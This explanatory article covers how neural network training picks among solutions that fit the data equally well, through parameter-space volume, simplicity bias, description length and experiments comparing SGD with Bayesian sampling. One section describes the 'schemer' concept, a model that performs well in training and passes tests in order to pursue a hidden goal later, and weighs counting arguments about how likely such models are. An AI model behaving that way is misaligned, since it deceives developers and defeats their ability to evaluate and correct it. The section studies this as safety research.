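# How neural network training chooses among solutions: parameter-space volume, simplicity, and the counting arguments about deceptive models

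## Many solutions fit the same data

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one solution to another when both fit the training data equally well. Neural networks depend on it heavily because they often have far more adjustable numbers than they need to reproduce their training examples. An enormous range of solutions will therefore reproduce those examples, and nearly all of them give useless answers on anything new, yet training tends to find useful ones. Researchers have tried to explain this by measuring what share of a network's possible settings each kind of solution takes up, or how short a description it has. In the early 2020s, some writers on AI safety applied the same style of reasoning to whether training might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

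### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or a stretch of text, into an output. The formula contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one part of the calculation affects the next. To train the network, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and look for parameters that make it small. They start from a random initialisation, in which a computer draws every parameter from some distribution, commonly a bell curve centred on zero. Gradient descent then repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

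A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training works. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and it is trained on a single example, in which input 1 should give output 1. With squared error, the loss is (ab − 1)². If a starts at 0.5 and b at 1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The slope of the loss is 2(ab − 1)b = −1 along a and 2(ab − 1)a = −0.5 along b. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves the parameters to a = 0.6 and b = 1.05, which raises the output to 0.63 and lowers the loss to about 0.14. Further steps bring ab arbitrarily close to 1.

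Large networks are trained on too many examples to compute the full slope at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of them. Because the batches and the starting parameters are random, two runs on the same data generally end at different parameters.

Different parameter settings can compute the same function. In the toy model, the settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) all multiply the input by 1. The many-to-one map from settings to functions is called the parameter-function map, a term that *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) takes from earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues. A "solution" can mean a single setting that fits the training data well or a region of such settings.

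### What the examples leave open

A task with two inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, has four possible input combinations and so 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. If the training data show only that 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, and 10 gives 1, two functions fit perfectly: OR, which outputs 1 on the missing input 11, and XOR ("one or the other, but not both"), which outputs 0. Further training on the same three examples provides no evidence for one function over the other.

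The number of functions that fit the same data grows very quickly with the number of inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used seven inputs, which make 128 possible rows and 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained on 64 rows and tested on the other 64. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit the training rows perfectly, and exactly one of them is right on all the rest. A learner that picked among the fitting functions uniformly at random did no better than chance on the unseen rows. Networks trained from 1,000 different random starts also learned many different functions, but they predicted the unseen rows far better than the random learner when the target function was simple, and did poorly when it was very complex.

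All of these learners fitted the training rows, so the difference between them comes from inductive bias rather than the data. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states that generalisation is impossible without such a bias, because a training sample is always finite. The bias can come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm, or additions such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) stresses that whether a bias helps depends on the target. A learner that leans towards OR is right when the target is OR and wrong when it is XOR, and no learner beats any other when averaged over all possible targets.

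### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics puts numbers on a bias. The prior is the weight each function has before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the training labels if that function were the true one; when the labels contain no noise, it is 1 for a function that matches them all and 0 for every other function. The posterior is the weight after the data, and Bayes' rule gives it as

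P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S),

where f is a function, S is the training set, and P(S) is the total prior weight of all the functions that fit.

If all sixteen two-input functions start with probability 1/16, the three examples rule out fourteen of them and leave OR and XOR with probability 1/2 each. If OR had started at 0.03 and XOR at 0.01, they would end at 3/4 and 1/4, because ruling out the other functions doesn't change the ratio between these two.

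Mingard and colleagues define the prior weight of a function as the probability that a neural network with randomly initialised parameters computes it. This is one form of parameter-space volume, the share of parameter space, under a stated measure, that produces a given function or behaviour. Random parameters favour simple functions, which is called simplicity bias. SGD does not perform a Bayesian calculation, and Bayes' rule alone is no reason to expect a training run to end at each function with its posterior probability. Experiments are needed to test whether it roughly does.

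### Description length

Another way to express a preference among solutions is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a model, or a model together with the data it encodes. The minimum description length principle, as *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) sets it out, scores a hypothesis H on data D by

L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H),

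which is the cost of stating the hypothesis plus the cost of stating the data to someone who already has the hypothesis.

Suppose someone has to send the 64 training labels of the seven-input task to a colleague who already has the inputs. Sending the labels directly takes 64 bits. The sender could instead send a rule that gets all but three labels right, plus six bits to identify each exception and a few bits to give the number of exceptions. This message is shorter if the rule takes fewer than about 40 bits to state. A lookup table saves nothing, because its description is as long as the labels. In Bayesian terms, if a hypothesis of L bits gets prior weight 2 to the power −L, the hypothesis with the highest posterior also gives the shortest total description.

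The description length of a trained network is less obvious, since writing out every parameter in full can easily take more bits than the data. Instead, a sender and receiver can train identical networks in step. The sender encodes each new label using the current network's predictions, and then both update their networks. They end up with the same trained parameters without ever sending them. The prequential regret is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding all the labels with the finished network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this regret can serve as an upper bound on a description length for the parameters, measured against the distribution of trained parameters that the training algorithm produces. A different reference distribution would give a different length.

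### Good behaviour with a different aim

OR and XOR differ on one harmless row, but the stakes are higher when two solutions have different goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Slightly more broadly, a schemer is a model that behaves as intended in training because this serves a different goal it expects to pursue later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model with the intended goal, which Carlsmith calls a "training saint", collects coins because coins are its goal. A schemer might want to make as many paperclips as possible over the coming decades, and collect coins because it has worked out that developers will alter or discard a model that doesn't. To do this, it has to understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the period over which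 training rewards it, and judge that performing well now will help that goal.

The two models collect the same coins on every training example, so they have the same loss and likelihood. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls them "behaviorally indistinguishable during training" and concludes that the inductive biases of training must decide between them. He compares a network trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. When the colours swap, the network could sort by colour or by form, and the training data don't determine which. Testing the model's behaviour may not help much, because a schemer has a reason to pass the tests. The two models behave differently when the schemer has a real opportunity to pursue its own goal, which comes after training has ended.

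Treating solutions as fitting the data equally well is a simplification. If a coding model can score higher by satisfying a faulty test than by doing what its developers meant, the intended aim earns less reward than some of its rivals, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts this as evidence against getting it. Carlsmith argues that a schemer may also perform worse, because it must do extra reasoning about its strategy. He adds that a strong enough bias toward one solution can outweigh small differences in fit, much as scientists sometimes keep a simpler theory that fits slightly worse.

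The kind of solution that training finds may depend partly on the order in which the network learns things. The degree of this dependence is called path dependence. Much of the argument, though, has been about how many solutions of each kind there are.

### Functions, settings and programs

Neural network solutions can be counted in at least three ways: as functions, parameter settings or programs. The three give different results even for OR and XOR.

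Counted as functions, there is one of each.

To count parameter settings one needs a network, and a single artificial neuron will do if it also receives the product of its two inputs. Let it output 1 when

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂ > 0

and 0 otherwise, and let each of the four parameters take whole-number values from −2 to 2. That makes 5⁴ = 625 settings. The example 00 requires b to be 0 or less, and the other two examples require b + w₁ and b + w₂ to be at least 1. Five combinations of b, w₁ and w₂ pass, and w₃ can be anything, so 25 settings fit all the training data. Of these, 24 compute OR. The only one that computes XOR is b = 0, w₁ = w₂ = 1, w₃ = −2, because w₃ has to cancel the other two weights and can only just manage it. If w₃ may run from −4 to 4, XOR gets 10 fitting settings out of 45, although the neuron can compute the same sixteen functions either way.

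Programs are descriptions in some fixed language, and the usual rule gives shorter ones more weight. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2 to the power −n, the probability of producing it with n coin flips. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) contains a small version of this in which the description is a logic circuit and its length is the number of gates. Six of the sixteen functions of two inputs need no gates (the two constants, the two inputs and their negations), and each gets a prior weight of 0.1106, compared with 0.0625 if all functions were weighted equally. The 0.1106 figure results if the weight falls by a factor of e, about 2.72, for every gate, in which case OR, with one gate, gets about 0.041 and XOR, with three, gets about 0.0055.

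| Unit | OR | XOR | Share of OR among the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Parameter settings of the neuron (−2 to 2) | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| Circuits, weighted by gates as in *Leveraged Learning* | 0.041 | 0.0055 | 88% |

A network's behaviour depends on the function it computes, but a learner that drew functions uniformly in the seven-input experiment did no better than chance, and trained networks clearly do something else. Gradient descent moves through parameters, so the natural first guess is that it is more likely to find functions that occupy more parameter-space volume. Programs are relevant because they give the cleanest definition of simplicity.

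The last two units are mathematically connected. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, start from the Solomonoff distribution, which weights a string of data by summing 2 to the power −n over all the programs that output it, where n is the program's length in bits. They construct one program that draws parameters from a model's prior, at ever finer resolution, and samples data from the result. The probability that it outputs a given string matches the model's Bayesian evidence (the probability of the data averaged over the prior) to within a factor of about 5. Because this program is one of those in Solomonoff's sum, the sum is always at least a fixed fraction of the evidence. This is only a lower bound, so it doesn't guarantee that something with a short program takes up much volume in any particular network. The fraction also depends on how many bits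 it takes to describe the model.

Arguments about schemers often count goals, a looser category than any of these. Carlsmith admits that the space of possible goals is not well defined and looks infinite, so saying there are "more" goals of one kind requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets too large to count. Parameter settings on a real computer, by contrast, are finite. A network with a million parameters stored at 16 bits each has 2 to the power 16,000,000 possible settings, and one could in principle ask what fraction of them produce schemers. That fraction could be small even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber the others, just as XOR makes up half of the functions that fit the data but only one twenty-fifth of the settings that do.

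## Why random parameters favour simple functions

The neuron that computed OR with 24 settings and XOR with one had whole-number weights, so its settings were easy to count. Weights in a real network vary almost continuously, so we instead ask how often randomly drawn weights compute each function. For the perceptron, the simplest neural network, we can work this out in a few lines of arithmetic.

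### A perceptron with two inputs

A perceptron is the same kind of neuron without the extra input x₁x₂. It outputs 1 when the weighted total of its inputs is positive, that is, when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0.

Most perceptrons also include the constant b, called the bias term (the name is unrelated to inductive bias). Leaving it out keeps the example small.

On input 00 the total is 0, so the output is always 0. The total is w₁ on input 10, w₂ on 01 and w₁ + w₂ on 11, so the signs of these three numbers determine the function. If both weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero, each combination of their signs has probability 1/4. Two positive weights have a positive sum, which gives OR, and two negative weights give the function that always outputs 0. If the signs differ, the sum takes the sign of the weight with the larger absolute value. Either weight is equally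 likely to be that one, so the two mixed-sign cases give four functions, each with probability 1/8.

| Function | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Weights that produce it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | both negative | 1/4 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | both positive | 1/4 |
| Copy x₁ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | w₁ positive and larger, w₂ negative | 1/8 |
| Copy x₂ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | w₂ positive and larger, w₁ negative | 1/8 |
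| x₁ but not x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger | 1/8 |
| x₂ but not x₁ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger | 1/8 |
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | none | 0 |

If all eight functions were equally likely, each would have probability 1/8. With random parameters, OR and the constant function are each twice that likely, while AND and XOR have probability zero. XOR would need two positive weights with a negative sum, and AND would need two negative weights with a positive sum, even though AND is about as simple as a function can be. Adding a bias term would make AND possible, but this kind of perceptron still could not compute XOR.

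### Any number of inputs

Grouping the functions by the number of inputs on which they output 1 gives four groups, each with a total probability of 1/4. "Always 0" outputs 1 on no inputs, the two "but not" functions on one, the two copying functions on two, and OR on three.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* proves that this holds in general. For a perceptron with n inputs and no bias term, the number of ones, T, satisfies

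P(T = t) = 2⁻ⁿ for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1,

provided that flipping the sign of any weight leaves its probability unchanged. The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. Suppose the sizes are 2 and 1. The function has three ones if both weights are positive, two if only the larger is, one if only the smaller is, and none if both are negative. With more inputs, T equals the number of subsets of the sizes that have a smaller total than the positive weights. The subset totals are almost certainly all different, so each of the 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns gives its own value of T.

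With seven inputs, more than 99% of all Boolean functions output 1 on between 47 and 81 of the 128 input combinations, so a uniform draw almost always gives a function in that range. The perceptron with random parameters produces a function in that range only 27% of the time. It computes "always 0" with probability 1/128, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for a uniform draw.

Functions with very few or very many ones are simple, because a formula can list the exceptions. With seven inputs and t ones, 7t − 1 uses of AND and OR are enough. But a function can also be simple with ones on exactly half the rows, as when it copies one input. The paper found a further preference for such functions. In its sample of seven-input perceptrons with weights drawn from a bell curve, the seven most common functions with 64 ones were the seven that copy a single input. This preference depends on the distribution of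 the weights. With five inputs, a copying function was about ten times as probable as the average function with the same number of ones when the weights came from a bell curve, but only about three times as probable when they came from a uniform distribution.

The theorem also depends on how the inputs are encoded. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs always get opposite outputs, so every function the perceptron computes has ones on exactly half the rows. The paper reports that this exception disappears as the network gets more layers.

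### A ceiling on complex functions

A more general argument comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a bit string x by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints it. A universal computer that runs random coin flips as its program therefore prints x with probability at least 2^(−K(x)). Leonid Levin proved that this probability is at most a constant multiple of 2^(−K(x)).

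Levin's theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks because they are not universal computers. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for a wide class of maps. To apply it to networks, we treat random parameter settings as inputs to the parameter-function map and write each resulting function as its column of outputs.

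The derivation rests on the fact that common things can have short names. Given the map, a short program can run through every parameter setting, record the function each one computes, and tabulate how often every function f occurs. A standard coding method then assigns f a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits. A function with probability 1/1024, for example, gets about 11 bits. The program and the codeword together describe f, so its complexity can't be much greater than the length of the codeword. A function with a long shortest description therefore can't be common. If the map itself is simple to describe, as a network architecture usually is, its own description adds little, and the result is

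P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the function. When a is 1, each additional ten bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about a thousand.

The map itself has to be simple. Dingle and colleagues tried a map built from a random matrix, which takes a long description. It produced some outputs far more often than others, but the common ones weren't especially simple.

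K also needs a substitute, because no program can compute it for every string. The usual choice is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from file compression. It counts the new patterns found while reading a string from left to right, so 010101… scores low and a sequence of coin flips scores high. The digits of π also score high, although a short program can print them, so Dingle and colleagues have to assume that the map doesn't produce many strings like that. With this substitute, the bound is a well-tested approximation rather than a theorem. Even with the true K, the proof holds only for sufficiently large complexities. The bound also doesn't show that a network favours any functions at all, only that if some are much more common than others, they will be simple. The perceptron theorem goes further by proving that a bias exists.

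An upper bound alone allows some simple functions to be very rare. Levin's theorem also gives a lower bound, because a universal computer can run the short program for any simple string, but a network may have no compact way to express that program in its weights, as with AND in the table above. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* reports that maps of this kind have many simple outputs with low probability. The total probability of these outputs is limited, because most inputs are complex, and *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the upper bound come from unusually simple inputs. A randomly initialised network will therefore usually compute a function whose probability is fairly near the bound, while a function picked from a list of all possible ones may have a probability far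 below it.

### Counting the functions of random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured these probabilities directly in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each, and one output. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. They drew between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ random parameter settings from several distributions and counted how often each function appeared.

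The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as could be measured with the samples, and the choice of distribution barely changed the overall curve. The most common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. If the law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the most common has a probability of about 1% and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since only about ten orders of magnitude can be observed even with 10¹⁰ samples.

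Direct counting does not work for larger networks, because almost no function would appear twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead took 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and recorded how a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights across an image, labelled them under 250 random parameter settings. They then estimated each labelling's probability with a Gaussian process, which exactly describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks. Labellings with fewer decision boundaries close to the images were more probable, as simplicity bias predicts.

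They also derived a limit on test error from the prior. Suppose a learner picks among the functions that fit m training examples in proportion to their prior probability. Its expected error rate ε then satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, where P(S) is the total prior weight of the functions that fit. If random parameters have a better chance of fitting the data, the guarantee is stronger. For 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, sorted into two classes, the limit for a convolutional network was 13.4% and the trained network's actual error was 2.3%. Working backwards, random parameters would label all 10,000 images correctly with a probability of very roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. That is absurdly small, but coin flips would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰.

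For CIFAR-10, the upper limit on error was 48.5%, hardly better than guessing, while the actual error was 32%. The limit did rise with the actual error when the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones. It relies on the Gaussian process estimate and on the learner following the prior, which gradient descent does not necessarily do.

### How far the input must change

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a result about a different kind of simplicity. They considered very wide ReLU networks with random bell-curve parameters that sort strings of n bits into two classes. For any given string, they asked how many bits one must change to reach a string in the other class. When n is large, the smallest sufficient number averages at least

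√(n / (2π ln n)).

When a neural network with random parameters classifies a string of 1,000 bits, flipping about 5 bits is enough to change the class if they are the most effective ones. If the bits are chosen at random, the number needed grows in proportion to the length of the string. In simulations it was about a third of the length, or roughly 330 bits out of 1,000. A classifier drawn uniformly from all possible classifiers is far more sensitive. Flipping one well-chosen bit is enough to change the class, and random flips change it after two on average.

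The reason is that each input bit has only a small effect on the output of a wide random network. Before it is converted to a class, this output is a number with some variance Q across random networks. Flipping one bit adds a random change with a variance of at most about 4Q/n. It therefore takes at least about n/4 flips for the accumulated change to become as large as the output and reverse its sign.

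Random networks almost never compute the parity function, even though a very short program can. Parity outputs 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and its two-input version is XOR. Because changing any single bit reverses the output, De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing parity shrinks exponentially with n. Random networks favour functions that are stable under changes to the input, which is a narrower preference than one for short programs.

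### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results leave some doubt about whether simplicity bias is what makes trained networks generalise. Ordinary networks all have this bias, so some other property they share could be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025; preprint 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by changing the strength of the bias.

The experiments used ten-layer networks with tanh units, which squash their summed input into the range from −1 to 1. With these units, changing the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, changes the prior. At σ_w = 1 the prior resembles that of a ReLU network. At larger values the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get nearly unrelated outputs. In samples of 10⁸ parameter settings, the preference for simple functions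 weakened as σ_w rose to 8.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 rows of the seven-input task. On the unseen rows, the σ_w = 8 networks did much worse than the σ_w = 1 networks when the target function was simple. The σ_w = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 networks most often learned simpler ones. The performance gap narrowed as the target became more complex.

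The chaotic network still has a strong simplicity bias by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it computes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. But the average is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of them still has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2 to the power K. If the probability of each one falls as 2 to the power −αK, all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

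2^((1 − α)K).

When α is 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. The researchers found nearly this at σ_w = 1. With a slightly weaker bias, such as α = 0.8, functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20. The bias of the σ_w = 8 network is also weaker than at α = 1, and training on 64 rows didn't make up for it.

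In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. All the learners did best when the limit matched the complexity of the target. As the limit rose, the error of a learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training data increased steadily, but the error of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed. The network's prior already gave complex functions little probability, so excluding them helped little.

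Changing σ_w also changes where training starts and how the loss responds to each step, so the worse results at σ_w = 8 don't by themselves prove that the prior causes them. Stronger evidence comes from a prediction the researchers made without training any networks. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by the chance that a function at that level would fit m random training rows, averaged over the five functions at that level with the fewest errors. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all rows fits all m training rows with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one that is wrong on a tenth of them fits 64 rows about once in 850 tries. The prediction matched the broad distribution of complexities that 1,000 training runs produced, for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training set sizes. The test is coarse because it groups functions by complexity and doesn't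 check how often training finds each one.

### From small tasks to larger ones

Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern on images. They trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger initial weights or more layers pushed the networks further into the chaotic regime, and test error rose. On MNIST, larger initial weights also made random networks more likely to compute complex labellings. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the more simplicity-biased network lost some of its advantage. They couldn't calculate the likelihoods for tasks of this size, so they couldn't repeat the seven-input prediction, and the case rests on the image results resembling the seven-input ones.

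Since a bias helps only when it suits the target, Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks in science reflects something about the structure of nature. They also see possible links to Solomonoff induction, which predicts by favouring short programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that such a method could be universal. He gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit a value that the predictor rates no more likely than the other. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never settles on the right answer. A neural network is a computable predictor, so there must be computable sequences it cannot learn, however well its prior suits ordinary data.

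All the probabilities in these studies describe untrained networks, on tasks much smaller than those of a modern language model. Mingard and colleagues offer them to explain why networks with so many parameters generalise at all, not why one good network outperforms another. They expect that much of the progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds during training, which sampling random parameters cannot reveal.

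## Does training choose solutions in proportion to their volume?

Networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random parameters until one set works. Gradient descent could end up at solutions that random draws almost never hit. If it does, we can learn little about trained networks from the volumes measured so far.

### Volume and density

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, split the odds of a training outcome into two factors. Take two regions of parameter space, A and B, that fit the training data equally well. Then

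P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

Volume again means probability under random initialisation. A region's density is the probability that training ends in that region, divided by the region's volume. Before training starts, the density is 1 everywhere.

Suppose A has 1,000 times the volume of B. If training favours settings in B tenfold, it is still 100 times as likely to end in A as in B. If it favours them 10,000-fold, it is 10 times as likely to end in B as in A. This arithmetic holds for any training method. The versions of the volume hypothesis make different claims about the density.

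The strong version of the claim is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density at a parameter setting would then depend only on how well it fits the data, so training would land in equally well-fitting regions in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. It holds in principle for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant of SGD that adds random noise to every step, but only after an unrealistically long run.

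They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training is fair between basins but not necessarily within them. A basin is the whole region of parameter space from which training descends to the same low-loss area. For gradient descent without noise, the chance of reaching the bottom of a basin is by definition the chance of starting in that basin. The weaker version also requires that solutions with a lot of low-loss volume have large basins, which needs evidence.

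Scherlis and Belrose also describe an even more modest claim, that the volume ratio is larger than the density ratio at the end of training. Under this claim, training can favor some solutions beyond what their volume predicts, as long as this effect is smaller than that of volume.

### Why the strong version fails inside a basin

A loss with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Let

L = ½(4x² + y²),

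which curves four times as sharply along x as along y, and let initialisation draw both parameters from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If gradient descent takes very small steps, then after a training time t it has multiplied x by e^(−4t) and y by e^(−t). At t = 1, the spread across runs is 0.018 in x and 0.37 in y, a ratio of about 20. At t = 2 the ratio is about 400.

A Bayesian sampler with a density proportional to e^(−L) would have spreads of 0.5 and 1, and their ratio would stay at 2 however long it ran. Gradient descent therefore narrows the spread of its endpoints along the steep direction far more than the posterior does, and the mismatch grows exponentially. Scherlis and Belrose note that random noise of equal strength in every direction would correct this mismatch. The noise in SGD doesn't correct it because it is stronger in the steep directions.

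All the parameter settings near the bottom of this valley behave almost identically, so the failure may not affect which function training finds. The failure matters more if a single valley contains solutions that produce different outputs on new inputs.

### Two claims under one name

Researchers use "volume hypothesis" for two different claims. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, mean that parameter settings with low test error take up most of the volume among all settings that fit the training data perfectly. Others use the term for a claim about the sizes of the low-loss basins around individual solutions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, describe this claim as the idea that training finds flat minima because they are large, and that flat minima generalise well. They also found sharp minima that generalise well but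 are too small for training to find easily. These minima became larger relative to the rest as the amount of training data increased.

A basin that generalises well can be much larger than any bad basin without holding most of the total volume. If there were a million bad basins and the good one were 10,000 times the size of each, it would hold only about 1% of the total.

Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume is a basic explanation under either reading, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the network. In the neuron example, OR took up 24 of the 25 fitting settings whether or not it was the right answer. They treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which one can define without knowing the target.

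### A million training runs against Bayesian sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the strong version by training the same network repeatedly and counting how often it learned each function. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits using 10,000 training images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different random starts, stopping each run after the first full pass with no training errors.

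The Bayesian sample was a million draws from a Gaussian process, which stands in for an infinitely wide version of the network. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of both samples, and the probability of each under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the Gaussian process. If all 10³⁰ functions were equally likely, we would not expect either sample to contain any function twice.

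The researchers found similar correlations with other networks and data, including convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing photographs, and a recurrent network trained on 45,000 film reviews. When they added max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the strongest signal in each patch of an image, the probability of the lowest-error function rose under both training and Bayesian sampling. They conclude that the parameter-function map is the main source of inductive bias, and that the optimiser and its settings have smaller effects.

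The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that error rates varied by test image and that errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a whole labelling was therefore close to the product of 100 per-image probabilities. If SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same few badly written digits, they will agree on the probabilities of hundreds of labellings.

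Bayesian sampling predicted SGD better than the neural tangent kernel did. The kernel describes an idealised form of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps. Its average error of 1.69% was close to the others', but it missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs.

The experiment has two further weaknesses. No run reached a function with many errors, so the researchers could only conjecture that SGD avoids such functions as strongly as the posterior does. The comparison also relies on the infinite-width approximation, which Pakman and colleagues say does not directly apply to practical networks.

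Comparing optimisers is another way to test the hypothesis. Adam and Adagrad are popular variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each parameter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such methods partly undo the parameter-function map, because their steps depend more on how the function changes and less on distance in parameter space. Simple functions would then benefit less from their volume, which might explain why these methods often generalise worse than SGD. In the MNIST experiment, however, Adagrad's probabilities also correlated closely with the Bayesian ones, and its average error was 1.53%, slightly lower than SGD's. The Adagrad networks had trained for 64 extra passes after reaching zero errors, so the error rates aren't directly comparable.

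### Guess-and-check

Another method, guess-and-check, uses no optimiser. It draws parameters at random until the network fits the training data. This gives an exact sample from the posterior, with no infinite-width approximation.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, first showed that some solutions fit the training data but fail on test data. They used SGD with a "poisoned" loss to train a network that fit 11 training points and failed on five test points. They then tested whether random guessing would often find such solutions, drawing every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1 for LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. The task was to classify images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The network was flexible enough to fit the training examples while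 getting every test example wrong.

Guess-and-check nevertheless had test accuracy very similar to SGD's and much higher than linear models'. Test accuracy was higher for wider networks and for solutions with lower loss, even though every solution classified all the training examples correctly.

The comparison with SGD depends on how the loss is measured and matched. Once a network classifies everything correctly, scaling up its weights can make the loss arbitrarily small without changing any prediction. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights in each layer before computing the loss, and compared guess-and-check only with SGD networks in the same range of loss. Without this matching, they say, SGD would do much better than guess-and-check, because most solutions that guess-and-check finds have higher loss.

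Comparing SGD with random sampling within loss ranges suggests that SGD has little advantage at a given loss. This covers only part of the original question, because the comparison excludes the effect of any tendency of SGD to reach low-loss solutions more often than random sampling does. If those solutions generalise better, that tendency is a useful bias of the optimiser.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of stochastic gradient descent or the architecture*, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein also used two classes and at most 32 training examples, but found that random sampling generalised worse than SGD. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, add that the gap was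 largest in wide networks, because extra width improved the results of SGD but not those of random sampling.

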